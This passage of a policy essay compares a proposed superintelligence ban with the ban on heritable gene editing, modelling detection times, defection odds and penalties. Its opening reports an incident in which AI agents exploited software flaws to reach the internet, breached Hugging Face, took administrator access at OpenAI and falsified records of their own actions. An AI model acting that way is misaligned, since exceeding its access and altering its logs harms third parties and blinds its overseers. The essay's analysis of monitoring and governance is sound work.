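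Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite much of this in support of their view. The harm appeared early, in systems well short of superintelligence, did limited damage, and was corrected by people. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible, paused part of its training work and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the kind of test where the trouble had occurred.

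But the agents got access on their own by finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI was also slow to notice. Its alert went off 68 days after the first note and eight days after agents began running commands at Hugging Face. On the same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The team that saw warning signs in late May had not made their significance clear to the people who handled the crash in July. Similarly, people in He Jiankui's circle of confidants knew enough to worry, but nobody with the power to stop his project heard about it in time.

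Containment also depended on the agents' goals. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Agents trying to survive or spread would have used the same access differently. Some of the actual agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators rely on those records, so a more capable system that was better at altering them could delay detection for much longer.

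OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved that monitoring after seeing how the breach happened, so it would probably get less warning of the next incident, which may look quite different.

### Whether a ban could act in time

A ban can prevent an offence only if the authorities detect the project and respond before it finishes. He Jiankui took about 20 months from organising his team to the transfer that produced the twins. Detection took 29 months, nine months too long to prevent the transfer, and the authorities then took about four days to respond.

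A superintelligence project that broke the ban with 100,000 H100s would need 117 days to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, at the chip speed used in the earlier calculation. If inspectors noticed the run after 45 days, and other governments needed 60 more to agree on the evidence, demand access, argue with the host country and get the chips switched off, the run would stop on day 105, 12 days before it finished. Both delays are illustrative, since no such agreement exists and nobody has measured them.

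If the defector had a better training method that needed a ninth of the compute, the run would take 13 days. The inspectors would not notice for over a month, so a faster response after that could not save the ban. Developers would reach this efficiency in two years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, or in slightly less than one year at Ho's best guess of tenfold. The defector could instead use the improvement to hide, by running about 11,000 chips for the original 117 days at a site that would be harder to find.

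Construction can give extra warning. xAI said it took 122 days to set up a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 2024, which was unusually quick. If inspectors could spot such a site as soon as work began, they would have 135 days before the defector finished training, with 122 days for building and 13 for training.

| Project | Days to finish | Days to detect and respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
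| 117-day run on existing chips | 117 | 105 | 12 days to spare |
| 13-day run on existing chips | 13 | 105 | 92 days too late |
| 13-day run in a new data centre | 135 | 105 | 30 days to spare |

The extra time is available only if the defector has to build something. A company that broke the ban in a data centre it already owned, or a state that had filled a hidden site with chips before the ban began, would give no such warning. This is a strong reason to register existing chips early. For declared sites, the remedy is permanent monitoring to shorten the lag, because diplomacy is unlikely to take less than 13 days.

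The 12 days to spare would not always be enough, because the 45-day lag would be an average. With a 60-day response, inspectors must discover the 117-day run within its first 57 days. If they were equally likely to find it on any given day and took 45 days on average, they would succeed about 72 per cent of the time. Cutting the response to 10 days would raise that to 91 per cent. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity of one of its models after the most severe kind of alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agreement could likewise require a data centre to stop first and explain afterwards. Governments would probably resist giving foreign inspectors that power, since false alarms would be expensive.

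A model may become dangerous before or after its training ends. The agents at OpenAI first exchanged messages and reached the internet while they were still in training, so a dangerous model might do harm before its run ends. A finished model, however, may need weeks of further work before it is dangerous, and inspectors could still seize it during those weeks if nobody had copied it. An embryo transfer leaves no such interval, and anyone who discovers it the next day is too late to prevent it.

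### When one defector is enough

The two bans also differ in how many failures they can tolerate. Suppose 50 companies and states are capable of building superintelligence and each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the ban. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one breaks the ban is 64 per cent. To keep that figure below 1 per cent, each one's chance of breaking the ban would have to be about 0.02 per cent.

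| Capable actors | Chance of at least one defector at 2% each | Chance each could have if the total is to stay below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.02% |
| 500 | Almost certain | 0.002% |

If 50 actors each had a 2 per cent chance of breaking the ban on heritable editing, one would break it on average. That would be a serious wrong to one or more families, but most people would still call the ban a success if it kept everybody else from trying. With superintelligence, if Scher and colleagues are right, the first offender could cause a catastrophe that left no courts to punish offenders and deter others, so an average of one would mean that the ban had failed.

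The figures assume that the actors decide independently. In practice, one defection would probably frighten others into following, which would add offenders without changing the chance of a first one. Shared influences would lower that chance. If all 50 actors responded to the same pressures and always acted together, the chance that any of them defected would be only 2 per cent. The real figure is presumably between 2 and 64 per cent.

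Detection can offset some of the temptation to break the ban. If inspectors stopped 90 per cent of attempts in time, each of the 50 capable actors would have a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one success would be about 10 per cent. With five capable actors, it would be about 1 per cent. The chip chokepoint therefore also helps by keeping the number of capable actors small. That number will grow if nobody acts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the current frontier in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, they think the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

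A defector may have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning people can each take some action on behalf of everyone but judge its value differently. The action goes ahead if any one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the decision falls to the person with the highest estimate of its value, who is also the most likely to have overestimated it.

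Suppose an action would do one unit of harm, and each person's estimate of its value is off by a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 58 per cent among five people and more than 99.9 per cent among 50. If the five followed a majority vote, the chance of going ahead would fall to 3 per cent.

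He Jiankui fits the pattern fairly well. Several of the scientists he consulted told him not to do it, and many other people had the skills to try. Wang and Yang write that they knew of no noteworthy work he had published in gene editing, and they think he probably underestimated both mosaicism and the risk of harmful changes. Ambition also played a part, since the court found that he had acted for fame and profit. In AI, the company most likely to go ahead would be the one most confident that it had solved the safety problem. With 50 companies judging for themselves, that confidence would be weak evidence that it was right.

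Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their reasons with the others, consider that the only person convinced is likely to be the one who is mistaken, or defer to a vote or a common authority. This advice can do harm when the majority is wrong. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's IVF research, partly because of ethical objections and worries about safety. They carried on with private money, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. If they had deferred, many families would have waited longer for a treatment that is now routine. A later decision can correct a mistaken refusal, though, while the scientists who want superintelligence banned doubt that a mistaken launch could be corrected.

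## What a defector can gain and whether penalties deter

The court in Shenzhen found that He Jiankui had acted for fame and profit. Very few couples need embryo editing, so the medical-tourism company he hoped to found could not have earned much. A company that broke a ban on superintelligence would be seeking a far larger gain, so a penalty that might deter a scientist could be too small to deter the company.

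### How few couples need an edited embryo

Many serious inherited diseases, including sickle cell disease, develop only in people with two faulty copies of a gene. If each parent carries one faulty copy, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease. When an IVF cycle produces five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is less than one in a thousand, so a clinic can test them and transfer a healthy one. Screening is useless only when every embryo will inherit the disease. This happens when both parents have two faulty copies, or when one parent has two copies of a gene that causes disease even in a single copy.

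Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that couples who could avoid passing on a disorder only through editing account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The researchers thought even that was probably too high, because they had not allowed for the way these diseases shorten lives. American IVF led to about 96,000 births in 2023, so such couples would have accounted for roughly one in 8,000 of them.

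The medical need is greater elsewhere. A 2020 report by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Most of those African couples could not afford IVF, so few of them would be paying customers.

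Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who advises the startup Preventive, would begin with these rare cases. If editing proved safe, she would then consider offering it to couples with only some affected embryos, such as a couple in which an older woman produces just two. If the woman has one copy of a gene, and one copy is enough to cause disease, there is a one in four chance that both embryos inherit it and she needs another cycle. But current methods require editing embryos before they can be tested, so the clinic would also have to inject the healthy ones.

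Some people in the field think the real market is enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He argued that screening had left editing with almost no medical benefit, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing would do much for a trait as complex as intelligence, but if it ever did, far more parents would want it.

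### The startups

Investors have still put some money into editing. Lucas Harrington announced the start-up Preventive in October 2025 with $30 million. Center for Genetics and Society's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* quotes his argument that correcting a few cells in an embryo is far easier than treating an adult who is already ill. Harrington had earlier estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for people already born routinely cost millions per patient. That is a fair argument for editing over gene therapy, but embryo screening is also cheap and doesn't alter anyone's DNA.

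Fortune (2025) reports that Preventive's backers include Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The Independent reports that Altman has also backed the company.

Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur, started a rival company called the Manhattan Project in August 2025. It aimed to make embryo editing a trillion-dollar business, according to *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another* (Cross, 2026). The company told NPR (2025) that it would go no further than preventing disease, but it would not disclose its funding, investors or timeline. These two aims are hard to reconcile, because a clinic that charged $1 million for each of a dozen births a year would earn $12 million. A trillion-dollar business would need customers who could have had a healthy child without embryo editing.

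Tie's company closed in March 2026 after what she called a "co-founder conflict", and she founded another, Origin Genomics, in New York. In its launch statement, the new company promised to work only in the United States and on severe inherited diseases, with an independent ethics board overseeing the research. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its technology on cells and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

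A third startup, Bootstrap Bio, had more ambitious plans. According to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025), it was raising money for technology that could eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits.

None of these companies is known to have tried to start a pregnancy, and each has commercial reasons to wait. American law blocks the clinical use of edited embryos. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related tool, prime editing, forbids licensees to use either one to modify the human germline. Undark reports concern that the startups will lobby to remove the American restriction or offer their services in countries with laxer laws.

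### What a ban on superintelligence would put at stake

Frontier AI already brings in far more money than the imagined clinic would. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, it takes in the clinic's annual income of $12 million in about an hour and a half.

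Anthropic went public on 19 November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day's trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) put the shares about 45 per cent above their offer price on 4 December, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion.

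Anthropic has not broken a ban, because none exists, and under the draft agreement it could keep selling access to its existing models. But its $2.2 trillion valuation is about 32 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and investors pay that much only because they expect the company to grow. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It would therefore be very costly for Anthropic to stop improving its models, even if its directors believed in the ban.

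Superintelligence itself might be worth much more than any present company. Scher and colleagues think that a developer who kept control of it might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and that perhaps one to ten people would hold that power if a private company built it first. They also warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A government might therefore want superintelligence for its armed forces, or fear that a rival would get it first. No government has a comparable reason to want edited babies.

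### Human cloning, which apparently nobody has tried

The ban on heritable editing may have held mainly because almost nobody had much to gain by breaking it. Human cloning is a similar case. Greely (2020) notes in *Human reproductive cloning* that many countries have never banned it, yet as far as he knows nobody has tried it since it became feasible.

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, several people said they would clone a human or claimed they had. The physicist Richard Seed promised to do it but seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group called the Raëlians, claimed 14 cloned children by 2004 and would not let outsiders test them.

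At that time nobody could clone a human embryo that survived long enough to be useful. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon did so in 2013, and in January 2018 a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys. Cloning a baby had become much more plausible, but the announcements had stopped.

Part of this is because there was little to gain from cloning. Researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells that a patient's immune system would accept. By 2007 they could make similar cells from ordinary skin, without eggs or embryos, so the main medical reason for cloning had largely disappeared before Mitalipov succeeded. He did not try to start a pregnancy.

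But Greely does not think the demand has disappeared. He says bereaved parents might still want a copy of a lost child, some young scientists still hope to become famous by breaking a taboo, and there are more self-absorbed billionaires than there used to be. He calls the absence of attempts a "real mystery". The difficulty of cloning probably explains part of it. The Chinese team needed about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births. An IVF clinic collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs at a time, so making 80 human embryos would take four to eight collections even if every egg could be used. Several women would also have to carry the pregnancies.

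Like cloning, IVF suggests that demand affects whether restraints hold, but in this case many people wanted the technology. The Medical Research Council's refusal to fund Edwards and Steptoe did little to stop IVF, which many infertile couples wanted. The parallel is loose because nobody had banned IVF.

Low stakes therefore explain fairly well why no company or state has cloned a baby, but less well why no eccentric has. For superintelligence, companies and states matter most. The norm against gene-editing babies has also faced little commercial pressure until recently. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left academic embryo research for a startup in 2025, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take editing into clinics, and then several companies appeared at once. If low stakes are the main explanation, the norm's record is weak evidence of whether a ban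 on superintelligence would hold against companies worth trillions of dollars.

### When a penalty is large enough

Suppose a defector gains G if its project succeeds and loses S if the authorities stop and punish it, which happens with probability p. On average, the defector gains from breaking the ban when (1 − p)G is greater than pS. Deterring it therefore requires p to be at least G/(G + S).

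| Gain compared with penalty | Chance of being stopped and punished needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |
| 1,000 times as large | 99.9% |

Applying this to He Jiankui requires putting a dollar value on his three years in prison. Suppose he would have paid $1 million to avoid them. Adding his fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, brings S to $1.43 million. If he expected to gain the same amount, a 50 per cent chance of punishment would have been enough to deter him. If he expected to gain $10 million from fame and his company, the chance would have had to be 87 per cent.

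Deterrence depends on the penalty that the offender expects. Before He Jiankui's trial, people who broke the Chinese rules usually got a warning or a notice of criticism, so a sentence that nobody had ever received could not have deterred him. He also planned to announce the births himself, which makes sense only if he expected the praise to outweigh any punishment.

He Jiankui's prison sentence may have deterred others. Greely thought it might have discouraged some ambitious young scientists, or at least made them more careful about where they worked. China then raised the maximum sentence to seven years, and as far as the public knows, nobody has repeated the experiment. That is weak evidence of deterrence, since few people had a reason to repeat it anyway. He Jiankui himself seems undeterred. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize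 CRISPR babies* reports that he has vowed to keep trying to create gene-edited babies and claims to have new funding.

The calculation also assumes that an offender who gets caught loses the gain. He Jiankui lost his company and his career in reproductive medicine, but he remains the first person to have created gene-edited babies. If an offender keeps everything he gained, the expected result is G − pS, and the probability of being caught needed to deter him rises to G/S. If the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain punishment won't deter him.

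He Jiankui's fine would be trivial for a large AI company. Anthropic takes in that much in less than four minutes. If breaking a ban would add $1 trillion to a company's value and the fine was $10 billion, the gain would be 100 times the penalty, and the authorities would have to stop and punish the company 99 per cent of the time to deter it. They could raise the fine, but they cannot collect more than the company owns.

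Prison deters the people a company needs more effectively than it deters the owners. A 26 per cent chance of punishment would be enough to deter an engineer who stood to gain $500,000 from an illegal project and who minded prison and a fine as much as the imagined He. A ban that threatened individual engineers and managers might therefore stop a project that the company's owners would have been willing to risk.

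### Success may put a defector beyond punishment

In April 2018, He Jiankui succeeded in establishing a pregnancy with gene-edited twins. A court could still imprison him twenty months later, because his success gave him no power to resist arrest. A developer that controlled a superintelligence might be able to resist a court order, bargain with its own government or become too valuable to prosecute. If the developer had lost control of the system, punishing the developer would not repair the damage.

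Only the chance of stopping the project beforehand would then count in the calculation. In the previous section's example, inspectors had about a 72 per cent chance of catching a 117-day training run in time. If the developer faced no other risk, the penalty would have to be worth at least 39 per cent of the gain to deter it, or $390 billion for a gain of $1 trillion.

Punishment afterwards would still be useful against lesser offences. A company that trained a model slightly over the compute limit would be far from superintelligence, and a court could fine it and order it to delete the model. Regular prosecutions might also persuade other companies that the authorities were serious, as He's trial persuaded Chinese scientists.

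### The danger to the developer itself

A superintelligence that escaped control would harm its developer along with everyone else. This gives a developer a reason for restraint that He Jiankui lacked, since any harm from his experiment fell on the children.

Suppose obeying the ban is worth 3 to a company, breaking it alone and succeeding is worth 10, and a disaster is worth −20. If the chance of disaster is d, breaking the ban is worth an average of 10(1 − d) − 20d = 10 − 30d, which is less than 3 when d is above 7/30, or about 23 per cent. A company that believed the danger was greater than this would obey the ban even without the threat of punishment.

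Not all heads of AI companies put the risk below that line. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In this example, breaking out would be worth 7 at 10 per cent and 2.5 at 25 per cent, the latter slightly less than holding back. The values are invented, but they show how much could depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure. The company most likely to break out would be the one with the lowest estimate of the risk, for the reasons Bostrom and his co-authors give.

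Fear of a disaster restrains a company much less if it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Suppose the winner of a race gains 10 if there is no disaster, a company that holds back gains nothing, and both lose 20 if there is a disaster, no matter who caused it. The chance of disaster, d, is the same whether one company races or both do, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. A company that is certain its rival will race then expects −20d from holding back and 5 − 25d from racing. Racing is better unless disaster is certain. At a 50 per cent risk, for example, the company expects −7.5 from racing and −10 from holding back.

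| Chance that the rival breaks out anyway | Risk of disaster above which holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 75% | 49% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 100% |

At a 23 per cent risk, each company would get a payoff of 3 if both held back and about −0.8 if both raced. Scher and colleagues describe the present race as such a collective action problem. They note that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he takes part because he believes it would happen without him.

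Two rivals in a hurry would probably take more risks than one developer with no competition. The example leaves this out, and it should make companies more cautious. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 23 per cent to more than 39 per cent, a company would do better to hold back, even with its rival already racing. But it would have to believe that its own entry raised the risk that much, and Musk's reasoning suggests that a company tends to think the opposite.

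Heritable editing doesn't create this trap. If one scientist edits an embryo first, the others lose a chance at fame, but waiting doesn't put them in danger.

### An agreement that holds without a court

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two rival powers would keep to an AI agreement if neither could punish the other in court. They propose chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to foreign governments how the chips had been used. They assume that once one side discovers a violation, it also abandons the agreement, and both sides race.

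In one model, the agreement is worth 1 and winning the race is worth U. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first defector wins, cheating has an expected value of U × (1 − d) × w. The agreement is stable as long as that is less than 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, values they consider reasonable, neither side gains by cheating unless it thinks it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection would keep a cheater's chance well below that, because the other side would start racing before the cheater had built much of a lead. Inspectors could therefore deter a state from cheating through quick detection alone.

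The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. Aarne and Petrie note that a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U, the value of winning, anywhere from 2 to 10. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating becomes worthwhile at a 56 per cent chance of winning when U is 2, and at only 11 per cent when U is 10. The first defector would have about a 50 per cent chance of winning even if it were detected instantly, so no inspection system could make the agreement stable by speed alone if U were above about 2.2.

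A high enough risk of catastrophe would stabilise the agreement even if the cheat were certain to win. The paper gives the threshold as 1/U, where U is the value of winning, but its formula gives 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5. The model probably also understates how cautious a government would be, because it treats coming second as no better than a catastrophe. A state that would much rather come second than face extinction has more reason to comply than the model implies.

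### Bills before the US Congress

Most leading AI companies are American, so US law is the natural place to start with them. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

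Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would presumably cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

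None of the three bills would ban superintelligence. Approval before release is the wrong safeguard against a developer that uses its model only internally, as a defector probably would. Liability deters only developers that expect to be around to pay, so it suits accidents with today's models better than a loss of control. Evaluators inside the company could interrupt a project, and a limit on capability growth is the closest any of the bills comes to a ban. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a developer would by then need about a thirtieth as much.

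### Enforcement against a state

American law does not bind a laboratory run by another government. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would first use incentives to bring countries in, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed outside would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If members found a state or a rogue group working towards superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft's main text does not list these means, but it compares them to past interventions against states that violated arms-control agreements.

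Sanctions take time to work, whereas the training run in the previous section's example took 117 days. A government that believed it was months away from a decisive advantage might accept years of sanctions to get it. Sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike could work faster, but the state attacked might retaliate, and several of the states that could afford such a project have nuclear weapons. Fear of an attack might also push a government to hide its project better or finish it sooner.

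Mistakes would also be dangerous. Suppose inspectors monitored 1,000 large data centres and wrongly suspected 1 per cent of them each year. If they also caught the one site that was breaking the agreement, ten of that year's eleven alarms would be false. An alarm that unreliable would justify switching off a site's chips for a day while inspectors checked, but not bombing the building.

Governments could also build enforcement into the chips, with locks like the expiring licences Bourgon describes. In one version that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a small group of major powers would have to keep signing software updates to keep the chips from locking. Withholding a signature would interrupt a forbidden project without an attack. But if every power had to sign, any one of them could threaten to shut down the others' chips, and a state that had secretly found a way around the lock could refuse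 to sign and disable everyone else's chips. Letting a majority extend the old software would reduce that danger, but with three powers, two could then act together against the third.

Scher and colleagues accept that a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They would limit the risk by sharing control among countries and defining each authority narrowly, and they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny. They also concede that leaving chips in existence gives a defector a short path to a breakout. If the chips and chip factories were dismantled, a defector would need perhaps a decade to rebuild them, but people would also lose the safe uses of AI, and governments would be less likely to agree.

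The United States and China would be the hardest to deter, because they would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement and no third party is strong enough to punish either one. The main threat each could make against the other is to resume its own development, as in Aarne and Petrie's model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might come to weigh the risk of a covert foreign project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In the example with two rivals, a government that saw a 75 per cent chance of the other cheating would break out unless it put the risk of disaster above 49 per cent. Inspections that convinced each government that the other was complying would bring that threshold back down towards 23 per cent without either side being punished.

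## Professional disapproval and agreement about the risk

Most people who could edit an embryo probably refrain because they think making an edited child is wrong, or know that their colleagues do, without ever weighing the gain against a prison sentence. Malo Bourgon bases the best case for learning from embryo editing on this disapproval. He made it in his Clearer Thinking interview, in reply to people who fear that a ban on superintelligence would need an international police state. Tens of thousands of people could do germline engineering, he said, but scientists agreed not to, and anyone caught doing it is ostracised and loses their funding. He concludes that a ban on AI would not fail merely because governments could not watch everyone, since they would prevent the large training runs and a shared belief that the risks are too great would restrain most of the people they missed.

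Suppose 30,000 people have the skills to make gene-edited babies. Only He Jiankui is known to have led a project that produced a pregnancy, so, taken at face value, one in 30,000 has broken the taboo. In the earlier example of 50 companies and states, each one's chance of breaking a ban had to be about one in 5,000 to keep the chance of any defection below 1 per cent. A norm as strong as the one against edited babies would make each one's chance six times lower than that.

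Most embryologists had nothing to gain from producing a gene-edited baby, so low demand may explain their restraint as much as the taboo does. Any of them would also have needed a clinic to produce one.

Bourgon also treats germline editing and recombinant DNA (DNA that biologists join together from different organisms) as one case, but the pause on recombinant DNA work was quite different. Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), describes how leading scientists stopped some of these experiments in the early 1970s because they feared that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer. A committee of scientists then asked for a worldwide pause, which university and industrial laboratories all observed. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions.

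Biologists now do recombinant DNA work every day, so Asilomar is a precedent for a short pause that its participants expected to end. ctrlalthuman (2026), in *Human Possibilities*, adds that the field was small, that nobody could expect to get rich by getting ahead of the others, and that the people most likely to break the rules had written them. Only the last of these conditions could easily be true of AI.

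### How censure reaches a scientist or a company

A biologist needs publications to get a post, a post to apply for grants, and grants to run a laboratory, so a refusal at any of these points can end a career. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, want to rely on such refusals instead of a moratorium or a treaty. The refusals could come from journals, universities, funders and professional bodies, or from fertility clinics and biotechnology companies that decline to provide a service. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, for example, requires authors to follow common ethical standards, and hundreds of journals outside the committee have adopted its rules.

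These gatekeepers had some power over He Jiankui. He registered his trial because he wanted to publish a paper in *Nature*, and the registration exposed him. He then lost the paper, his university post and the right to apply for research money. But the censure that Bourgon describes came after the twins were born. Before that, He was on unpaid leave and, according to the investigators, had raised the money himself, so his employer and funders had little to withdraw. The scientists who disapproved in private did not stop him.

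Professional disapproval would put much less pressure on an AI company. It can sell a model without publishing a paper, and a company breaking the ban would want to keep its work secret anyway. It pays for research from revenue and investment. Conferences could refuse its papers and turn away its recruiters, which might make hiring harder. A university can discipline a scientist who breaks the rules, but a defecting company would itself be ordering the violation.

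He Jiankui expected admiration for creating the first gene-edited babies, but he was condemned instead. AI researchers still admire the team that builds the strongest model, so a taboo against superintelligence would have to change what the profession rewards.

Employees and customers have more power over a company than journals do. Training a frontier model takes many skilled people, and they can refuse or resign. Customers could fairly easily boycott a company that broke the ban if law-abiding rivals still sold models of similar quality, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow. But they would have to know about the project, and a boycott would not affect a military laboratory, which has no customers.

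### RAND's comparison of AI with genetic engineering

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds three similarities between AI and genetic engineering. In both fields, private companies lead development but look to national and international bodies for principles, and researchers are often the ones who point out the dangers. Human germline editing and AI also attract substantial research money, promise enormous benefits and interest scientists in many countries.

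The first two similarities have held up well. The third is only broadly true, because the amounts of money are so different. About every four hours, Anthropic takes in as much money as the embryo-editing startup Preventive has announced in total funding.

Vermeer also finds three differences. AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and he treats genetic engineering as if it were not, setting biological weapons aside. Genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things such as cell cultures or patients, which existing laws cover, whereas AI development produces software. Genetic engineers also broadly agreed that their technology carried meaningful risks, even when they disagreed about what to do, while AI researchers had no such agreement.

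The second difference matters less for training, which needs many chips, than for finished models. Vermeer suggests borrowing from nuclear governance if dangerous AI needs substantial resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, and from the governance of genetic engineering if it becomes easy to build. By that reasoning, governments would rely mainly on monitoring chips for now, and increasingly on professional norms as better training methods made small clusters more useful.

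Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research would be unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks. He cites the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which asked developers to pause giant AI experiments. Developers ignored it, including many who had signed. He adds that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks might change this, but that a pause might still need trusted organisations to turn the consensus into guidelines.

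### Calls for restraint from inside the companies

Since Vermeer wrote, more people inside AI companies have publicly called for restraint. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of warning he had in mind, though it did limited damage. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the next day there were 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

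The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not ask anyone to stop, so a signatory could keep working on the next model without breaking any promise.

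Still, the signatories could be a substantial share of the people a defector would need. If every signatory can contribute to frontier research, they make up about 12 per cent of a pool of 10,000 such people, a figure within Scher and colleagues' range, or about 4 per cent of a pool of 30,000. Some signatories probably do other jobs, which would lower these shares.

In September, Amodei called on companies to slow down, and other major developers supported him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Policymakers' reactions were mixed. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

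In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He argues that the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI, and rejects the idea that developers face a fixed chance of disaster. Supporters of a ban could accept that argument and still say that nobody yet knows a safe way to build superintelligence.

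Amodei's plan has little support in Washington so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Amodei's motives are hard to separate from his company's interests, but a rule that delayed every leading developer would also delay Anthropic.

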